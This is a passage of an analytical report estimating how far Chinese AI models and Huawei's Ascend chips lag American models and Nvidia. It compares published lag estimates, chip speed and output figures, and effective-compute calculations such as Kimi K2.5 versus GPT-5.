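| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
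| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |

On the last six benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 averages 88 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 87 percent. Those scores alone would support DeepSeek's claim that its model was level with one released in February. But on the first three, DeepSeek V4 averages 41 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 56 percent.

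CAISI's weighting increases the effect of those three benchmarks. It gave each of the five fields equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. The three would therefore carry half the total weight among these nine benchmarks, although the exact shares may differ in CAISI's full calculation, which covered 16. DeepSeek V4 is 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 in a plain average of the nine scores, and 7.7 points behind if each field counts equally.

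There is a good case for weighting the fields equally. The mathematics tests are too easy for current models to show much of a gap, yet they would make up a third of the result in a plain average. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored at least 90 percent on all of them. But the choice of weighting is a matter of judgment, and an analyst who cared mainly about science and mathematics could defend a much shorter lag.

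The more serious objection is that outsiders can't check some of the evidence. CAISI built PortBench and keeps its tasks secret, and when it published the result it had promised a full description but not released one. The ARC Prize Foundation controls the ARC-AGI-2 questions. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Private benchmarks are useful because they are secret, so the secrecy is a drawback of the method and not a sign of bad faith, but it requires readers to trust an agency with a stake in the answer.

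Two comparisons make the result more believable. Ihle, who has no such mandate, found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, though the two estimates are not fully independent because both use ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4 also did badly on the hacking test, which uses challenges from a platform at Arizona State University and which CAISI does not count among its uncontaminated tests. This suggests the model has a real weakness in long or unfamiliar tasks, in addition to any advantage it gained from familiar questions.

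Even a correct lag estimate for DeepSeek V4 would not settle how far behind China was. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 and Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scored 54. If Kimi K2.6 was the better model, China's lag was somewhat shorter than DeepSeek's.

### Whether the gap is growing

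The estimates disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking, as well as about its size. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that it had fallen from almost 10 months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. AISI found a smaller fall in the lag in hacking skills, which had been between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025. Ihle found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

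Much of the fall in the lag that yaroslavvb found depends on a single starting point. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, because Claude 3 Opus had already reached its level in March. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 scored about six points higher than Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed model to beat it was o1-preview, which came out three and a half months before DeepSeek V3. If the ECI figure is the starting point, the lag does not fall dramatically.

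Doubleword repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed just under five months throughout, even as the lag on the headline index shrank. Coding accounted for a large part of the improvement in models, so an index that leans toward coding could make open models appear to be catching up in general when they were mostly catching up in coding.

The research company SemiAnalysis objects to using one fixed set of tests for all years, because each benchmark suits a particular era. It compares open and closed models era by era, using the tests that mattered then. This avoids judging a 2023 model on tasks nobody was trying to solve at the time, but it makes lags from different eras hard to compare.

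For time horizons, whether the lag is shrinking depends on how fast closed models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found open models 4.4 months behind. In that fit, the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the lag should be shrinking. But METR later estimated that the horizon of recent models doubles about every 3.5 months. If that is the right rate for the closed frontier, open models are falling further behind. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and has an interest in finding that the lag is shrinking, though its fit could be right for the period it covers.

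Raschka's release-day figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. With so few major releases, one strong model can make the lag appear to be shrinking.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Models compared | Scale | Rule | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed, since 2023 | ECI | Average over the period | 3 |
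| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American, since 2023 | ECI | Scores within one point count as equal | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed, January to May 2026 | ECI | Ahead in 5% of recalculations, or strictly higher score | 4, or 6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 16 benchmarks in five fields | Similar model and fitted trends | About 8 |
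| DeepSeek, reported by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | Similar model | About 2 |
| Ihle, May 2026 | Open and closed | 9 public and 8 private benchmarks | Time between first crossings of a threshold | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Artificial Analysis index | First closed model with an equal or higher score | 3.4 |
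| Doubleword, June 2026 | Open and closed | 18 benchmarks | Average of separate lags | Just under 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | Similar model | 4–7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed | METR time horizons | Fitted trends | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber ECI | Date when closed models had the same score | 6–7 |
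| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model with an equal or higher score | 3.1 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo and closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model with an equal or higher score | 5.8 |

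## How far behind one chip maker is

Estimates of how far Huawei is behind Nvidia vary widely, even though chip makers publish the speed of their products, which should make chips easier to compare than AI models. In 2025 and 2026, well-informed people put Huawei one generation behind, four years behind, a factor of three behind in speed, and a factor of 25 behind in output. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things.

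### Counting generations

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has described its individual chips as behind Nvidia's "by a generation", according to Oninvest's *Huawei has found a way to compete in the AI race*. A generation is about two years at Nvidia's recent pace, with its main designs dated 2022 (H100), 2024 (B200) and the second half of 2026 (Rubin). Huawei says it now brings out a generation of its Ascend AI chips every year, as Lockwood notes in a reference page on the series, so a generation is one year at Huawei's pace.

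The gain per generation also varies. The speeds below are for FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Most come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an Epoch AI newsletter. The Ascend 950DT figure is Lockwood's.

| Chip | Year | Trillion calculations a second (FP16) | Compared with previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | |
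| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 2.5× |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.2× |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 2.3× |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 1.1× |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | 2019 | 256 | |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | 1.5× |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 2.0× |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 547 | 0.7× |

The two steps from the V100 to the H100 took five years and made Nvidia's chips 7.9 times as fast. The two steps from the H100 to the B300 took three years and made them 2.5 times as fast. One could also count the B300 as an improved B200 rather than a new generation.

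Huawei's 950 is slower at FP16 than the earlier 910C, though it would count as progress if the lead were measured in chip generations. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, which come mainly from SMIC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because SMIC's less mature process leaves more defects, and a smaller die is more likely to be free of them.

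### Performance per chip

How far one chip leads another depends on the measure used. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers but lose some precision, so designers have added 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit (FP4) formats, which are especially useful for running finished models. The B300 is 4.6 times as fast as the 950DT at FP16 and 6.75 times as fast at FP4, where the B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS (thousand trillion calculations a second) and the 950DT reaches 2. But the B300's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and the logic dies, is only twice as high.

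McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projected that the ratio would reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. McGuire used total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. Huawei's 910C scores about 12,000 and its newer 950 about 8,000, a third less, though only the 950 can handle the shorter number formats.

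McGuire took both companies' advertised speeds and planned release dates at face value. The article argues for keeping export controls, and a widening gap supports that argument, but advertised speeds probably understate the gap. Huawei's 910C is 76 percent as fast as Nvidia's H100 by advertised speed, but DeepSeek's researchers measured about 60 percent. Epoch AI also expects the real gap to be wider than the advertised one, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps its chips in use more of the time.

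Huawei's gap with Nvidia is smaller when performance is measured per dollar. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar as Huawei's and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent. If $20,000 was the price before that increase, the 950DT now provides less memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

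### Years since Nvidia shipped an equal chip

Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei is four years behind comes from comparing the 950DT with the H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 950DT is about half as fast as the H100 at FP8, so four years is the time since Nvidia first shipped a faster chip. Counting from the A100 of 2020, which is slower than the 950DT, would give a lag of six years. On memory bandwidth, the 950DT has passed the H100 and is about two years behind, because Nvidia's chips with higher bandwidth came out in 2024.

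A lag in years and a ratio can move differently. Suppose Huawei always stays 3.5 years behind. Its newest chip then equals Nvidia's best chip of 3.5 years ago, so the ratio between them is the amount by which Nvidia has improved since. If Nvidia's chips become g times as fast each year,

ratio = g^3.5

If g is 1.58, the ratio is 5, and if g is 2.25, it is 17. These growth rates are illustrative and chosen to fit McGuire's two ratios; neither McGuire nor Epoch AI used them. At these rates, Huawei could be five times weaker than Nvidia now and seventeen times weaker later while staying 3.5 years behind. This would only require Nvidia to speed up and Huawei to speed up equally 3.5 years later.

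The actual growth rate of Nvidia's chip speed depends on the number format. From the H100 to the B300, speed at FP16 rose by a factor of 1.36 a year. Comparing each chip in its fastest format, FP8 for the H100 and FP4 for the B300, gives a factor of 1.9 a year. A lag of 3.5 years would mean a speed ratio of about 3 at the first rate and about 9 at the second.

The illustration favors Huawei in one respect, because it assumes that Huawei's chips never get worse. The 950 scored below its predecessor, so part of the widening gap that McGuire forecast may reflect a longer lag.

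### Whether the gap is closing

In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman gave a more favorable account of China's progress. They found that the best Western chip had been about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but the B200 was only three times as fast as the 910C. They thought China would stay at least one generation behind for the next few years, and did not expect it to overtake the West.

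Starting the comparison in 2018 strongly affects the result. Huawei released the 910A the following year, and at FP16 it was twice as fast as Nvidia's V100. Huawei has lost ground since then. The H100 was 2.6 times as fast as the 910B in 2022, the B200 was 3 times as fast as the 910C in 2024, and the B300 is 4.6 times as fast as the 950DT. Huawei's early success also depended on TSMC, which made the 910A until the US government stopped it in 2020, as McGuire notes. Another Chinese company, Biren, designed a chip in 2022 that was slightly faster than the H100 on paper, but it never went into mass production.

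Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in memory bandwidth grew from 2.5-fold to 5.5-fold. Nvidia went from 8 terabytes a second in the B200 to 22 in Rubin, while Huawei went from 3.2 in the 910C to 4 in the 950DT. Blablová and Rahman had found that bandwidth was growing by 24 percent a year in Chinese chips and 13 percent in others, and suggested that Chinese chips could draw level within a generation if this continued. They also warned that export controls on high-bandwidth memory might prevent it.

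Epoch AI forecast that Huawei's chips would remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, and that the ratio of chip speeds at FP4 would reach 17.5 in 2027. That ratio fits a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin, at about 35 PFLOPS, with Huawei's 950. Huawei then published a faster schedule on September 17, 2026. The schedule's speeds come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

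| Huawei chip | Release | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 |

If Huawei keeps to this schedule, Rubin will be about 9 times as fast as Huawei's best chip at FP4 in early 2027, and a little over 4 times as fast once the 960PR arrives. AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) treated the announcement as a sign that the gap was narrowing.

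The improvement is much smaller outside FP4. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR has twice the expected FP4 speed but is no faster than the 960DT at FP8. The 960PR's memory bandwidth of 2.4 terabytes a second is also lower than the H100's. Huawei designed the chip mainly for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's request, which needs a lot of calculation but less data movement. For the 970, Huawei raised its FP4 target from 8 to 14 PFLOPS but lowered its FP8 target from 4 to 3.6.

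The lag in 2027 will therefore depend on the format. At FP8, the 960DT will match the H100 more than four years after Nvidia began shipping it. At FP4, the 960PR will come close to the B200 less than three years after its release, over a year earlier than Epoch AI expected. After 2027, the new schedule roughly matches Epoch AI's forecast. The 970 would pass the B300's FP4 speed about three years after the B300's release, and the 980, due in 2029, would still be slower than Rubin.

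Huawei could fall short of these plans, but it delivered the 950DT on time. Its 2025 schedule had promised the chip for the last quarter of 2026. The first computing cluster built with the chip began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

### Total output

Huawei is much further behind in total output than in the speed of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Measured in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates mainly from FP8 speed, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips, each with nearly seven times the computing power on average, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei,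 it would be 6 percent.

McGuire reached similar shares with different assumptions. The main scenario has Huawei making 1 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 6.75 million, which puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips below 3 percent of Nvidia's. A more generous scenario doubles Huawei's production and gives about 4 percent. For 2025, the generous scenario assumed 800,000 Huawei chips, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and still gave only about 5 percent. Epoch AI later arrived at the same number of chips, so McGuire's main scenario was probably too low for that year.

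Both comparisons leave out other companies. McGuire estimates that Google's AI chip output equaled about a third of Nvidia's in 2025, while that of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would have equaled at most about an eighth of Huawei's. Including these companies wouldn't bring China's total much closer to that of the US.

According to Epoch AI, the main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory. Huawei still relies on foreign supplies of it. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to run out in 2026.

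| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make using only high-bandwidth memory from China. In 2026 that would be about half a percent of Nvidia's output, rising to about 1 percent in 2028. These figures leave out the 950PR, which doesn't use high-bandwidth memory. Adding it to the 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would bring the 2026 figure to about 2 percent. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans of further chips with slower memory, but the 960PR will have only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, which suggests that Huawei may make another.

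Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But over the same period, the amount of calculation Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory would rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing output of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

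A gap in output can also be measured in years. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia is already making more than that in 2026, so even in this scenario Huawei would be more than four years behind in output.

Sources disagree about whether memory is the only important limit. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But the Huawei executive Yu Chengdong has said that China's advanced factories can't meet demand for both phone and AI chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Phones don't use high-bandwidth memory, so Yu's remark suggests that logic dies are scarce too. Epoch AI may still have ranked the two shortages correctly, since rising memory costs were the main reason for recent increases in Ascend prices.

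Huxiu also reported that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market. Xu gave no figures, but the claim is plausible even if Ascend's output is very low, because Nvidia can sell little in China. Its licensed H200 sales there brought in less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Xu also said that Huawei was far from meeting Chinese demand.

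### Linking many weaker chips

To compensate for weaker chips, Huawei connects more of them into what it calls a SuperPoD, a set of machines that works as a single computer. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910Cs and competes with Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The totals below are calculated from Blablová and Rahman's figures for each chip.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B200 chips |
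|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Speed at FP16 | 289 PFLOPS | 162 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Power used by the AI chips | 269 kilowatts | 72 kilowatts |

The Huawei system is 1.8 times as fast on paper as the Nvidia rack and has more than three times as much memory. But it needs over five times as many chips and 3.7 times as much power, or about twice the power for each calculation. A smaller system with 215 Ascend chips would match the Nvidia rack's speed. The power gap is probably wider than these figures show, because they leave out the network, and Huawei's system needs many more optical links between racks.

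Linking chips works well only if they can exchange data quickly, as AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) points out. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time. The chips in the CloudMatrix 384 can too, at a little under half the speed per chip. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has up to 8,192 chips, too many for such a network. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the full system. Data traveling between distant chips passes through shared connections, where it may be delayed.

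How much this matters depends on the workload. Many recent models are divided into specialized parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips means sending many very small messages, which suits Huawei's design better than moving large blocks of data would. Programmers can also try to keep most of the traffic between neighboring chips. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times, thinks such system-level engineering is narrowing the effective gap. He may be right, but Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to check. Its software is also a weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

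Huawei's advertised figures for the Atlas 950 also confirm how much weaker its chips are. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* reports that the system has 6.7 times as much computing power as Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin rack. But it has 114 times as many chips, so each Rubin chip has about 17 times as much computing power as each Ascend chip (114 / 6.7).

Stronger chips reduce the need for such large systems. In 2025 Huawei planned to link 15,488 Ascend 960s. The Atlas 960E, presented in September 2026, links up to 4,096. By Lockwood's figures, it matches the total speed of the Atlas 950 with half as many chips.

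Linking chips can give one customer a powerful computer, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems. If 1,000 of them had 384 Ascend 910Cs each, they would equal about 290,000 H100s. Nvidia produces the equivalent of that in roughly five days at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2026. Huawei's newest chips are scarcer still. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data center in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

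## What a hardware advantage is worth in model performance

Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Both can be true because faster chips are only one source of better models. Developers also use more chips for each training run and find methods that need less computation. Together, these advances improve the best models as much in a few months as faster chips alone would in several years.

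### Effective compute

To compare gains from hardware with gains from software, researchers express both in one unit. Compute here means the number of operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, relative to a base year. Multiplying them gives effective compute:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a leader trains with nine times as much compute as a follower, but the follower's methods are three times as efficient, the leader has three times as much effective compute. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which splits the gap into a hardware part and a software part:

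log (effective compute ratio) = log (compute ratio) + log (efficiency ratio)

In the example, the hardware part is log 9 in the leader's favor, and the software part is log 3 in the follower's favor, which cancels half of the leader's hardware advantage. The hardware part depends on the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run, so a developer with slow chips can compensate by using more of them or training for longer.

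Efficiency is much harder to measure than compute. Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Models in the same family share methods and data, so comparing models of different sizes within a family gives an estimate of k. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, the estimates averaged 0.168. Among models that set new records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

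The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three model families gave yearly rates of 5, 4 and 20, each based on only four models. Allowing for statistical error, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were most suspicious of LLaMA 3.1, the family with the highest rate, but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also got a central estimate of ninefold when they followed the models with the best methods for their time instead of those with the highest scores.

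The equation also implies diminishing returns. On the public ECI, where one of Ho and colleagues' units is about 24 points, multiplying compute by ten adds about nine points, and the next nine points require another tenfold increase.

### Converting compute into time

A compute advantage can be stated as the time that better methods would need to make up for it:

years = log (compute ratio) / log (yearly growth in efficiency)

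For a ninefold advantage and sixfold annual growth, this is log 9 / log 6 years, or about 15 months. If efficiency only triples each year, the same advantage lasts two years.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Time to make up a ninefold compute gap |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 24 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months |

These times are forward lags for a follower whose compute never grows. The backward lag is shorter because the leader's compute was smaller in the past. Ho and colleagues found that the record score rose by 0.55 units a year, and that better methods accounted for 0.297 of this. By their equation, the rest would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. With better methods included, effective compute at the frontier would grow about 26-fold a year. At that rate, a leader with nine times the follower's compute and equally good methods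 was at the follower's current level eight months ago. The forward lag is also eight months if the follower's effective compute grows at the same rate.

The same arithmetic converts a lead in chips into a lead in models. Nvidia's chips have recently become between 1.36 and 1.9 times as fast each year, depending on the number format, so four years of progress makes them 3.4 to 13 times as fast. Frontier models gain that much effective compute in about five to nine months. If two developers had the same number of chips and equally good methods, but one used chips four years behind the other's, its models would be about five to nine months behind.

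That is close to the published estimates of China's model lag, but the match is partly a coincidence, because Chinese developers don't have the same number of chips as American ones and many of their chips come from Nvidia.

### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

A better test is to compare two models with estimated training compute. In the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 and has an estimated training compute of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴. Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months, using about an eleventh of the estimated compute.

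An elevenfold gap in compute corresponds to a difference of almost ten points under Ho and colleagues' equation. Sixfold yearly growth in efficiency would have given Moonshot a 2.3-fold efficiency gain in the time between the two releases, which would add 3.4 points. Kimi K2.5 should therefore have scored about six points below GPT-5, but it scored less than two points below.

| | Factor | ECI points |
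|---|---|---|
| Gap in training compute | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| Average efficiency growth between the releases | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Actual score gap | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Unexplained | 3.1 | 4.5 |

(The last three factors multiply to the first, and the last three point values add up to the first.)

Moonshot thus seems to have got about three times as much from its compute as average progress would predict. Faster progress in methods probably doesn't fully explain this, because efficiency would have had to grow more than 60-fold a year, which is above the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

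The compute figures are too uncertain to rely on the threefold factor. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Kimi K2.5 "likely" and its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative". When a developer doesn't report its compute, Epoch AI may estimate it from the type of chip, its peak speed and the share of that speed reached in real training runs. It sometimes has to guess the type of chip from the developer and the year. If OpenAI used only a third of the estimated compute for GPT-5, no difference in scores would be left unexplained. The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.5 runs from 145.1 to 154.6, so an error in that score alone could account for about three of the unexplained 4.5 points.

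Another pair of models, with better compute estimates, shows the same pattern. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 scored almost exactly the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the estimated compute. Average efficiency growth over those three months accounts for a factor of only 1.6, which leaves a factor of five unexplained. Epoch AI labels the R1 compute estimate "confident" and the Claude estimate "likely".

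But compute also predicts scores poorly among American models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, almost eight times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 2.6 points higher. The equation works better for GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released two days apart. GPT-5 had about 13 times the estimated compute, for which the equation predicts a ten-point advantage, and it scored nine points higher.

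Chinese developers' progress over time also fits the equation well. Between the updated R1 and Kimi K2.5, eight months apart, they gained six points while training compute rose by less than 50%. That implies efficiency grew five- to sixfold a year, close to the average. The starting level doesn't fit, since by these figures DeepSeek was already far more efficient than Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Either the estimates of American compute are too high, or something raises the scores of Chinese models more than their training compute would suggest.

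### From a country's chips to one training run

A training run can use chips from anywhere, so a country's lag in making chips doesn't determine how much compute its developers have. Blablová and Rahman found that developers trained more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally and smugglers brought in tens of thousands more. A developer can also rent chips in another country's data centers, and those chips don't appear in its own country's import figures.

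Developers get the most from scarce Nvidia chips by saving them for the work that needs them most. According to Blablová and Rahman, ByteDance and Tencent planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and run finished models on Huawei's chips. Huawei's weaker software matters less for running models, because that work is easier to move to an unfamiliar chip than training is.

Imported chips help explain the size of Chinese training runs, but they can't explain why Kimi K2.5 did so well for its compute, because the elevenfold gap already includes every operation, whichever chip performed it.

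A country's compute is also divided among many users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that adding the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. The gap between two leading laboratories can therefore be much smaller than the gap between their countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one nationally, but only about 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. At the frontier's pace, a ninefold advantage is worth eight months and a 3.5-fold advantage between four and five.

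AI companies use compute to serve customers and to run experiments that help researchers find better methods, as well as for final training runs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how much compute goes to each use and let an auditor check the figures. In their hypothetical example, 64 percent goes to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers. Anthropic now publishes its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Few other developers publish anything similar, so outsiders who know how many chips a company has still can't tell how large its training runs are.

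### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient indicator of what a model can do. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) writes that many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations and that the count includes reinforcement learning.

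Outsiders had generally assumed more than Kaplan disclosed. In that discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute behind frontier models, revises down an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models. An error of that size in the estimate for GPT-5 would be enough to account for the unexplained part of the gap with Kimi K2.5. Kaplan's disclosure makes such an error by Epoch AI more plausible, but doesn't show that one occurred, since it concerns a different company.

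The disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, and Nesov points out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). This belief is flattering, and Anthropic can't check it without figures that its rivals keep secret for competitive reasons.

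Even so, given this figure, the size of a training run is a poor measure of a lead. A run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 17 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, so most of the 2026 Claude models had less than a 17-fold compute advantage over it. Some of them were at the frontier, while larger models from other companies were not.

It also changes how much China's own chips could do. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei hoped to make that year could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. They considered this too little for a leading model, because many developers would share the chips, much of the capacity would go to serving users, and large groups of Huawei chips had worked inefficiently. But a Chinese developer with methods as good as Anthropic's would need only about 10²⁶ operations, or 1 percent of that theoretical capacity, to train most of the 2026 Claude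 models. The number of chips is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2025, though software remains a serious one, as DeepSeek found when it failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips.

Regulators who use training compute to decide which models to cover face the same problem. Anthropic supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it backed a California law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by IT之家, said the higher threshold alone would miss some capable models, and that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

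backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would fail, because smaller clusters that nobody monitors could soon train dangerous models. Nesov is less pessimistic. If Anthropic's Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and methods discovered since then made training three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Those figures are guesses, but the argument is sound. A limit on compute can work for some time even if efficiency is rising, provided that the dangerous capabilities still require more compute than an unmonitored developer has.

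Kaplan's figure concerns individual runs and is compatible with compute being valuable. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers, but developers also use compute to run experiments that produce better methods. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress to better algorithms, and counts compute for experiments among the things they depend on. A developer's efficiency gains may therefore come partly from its hardware, even though the equation for effective compute assigns them entirely to software.

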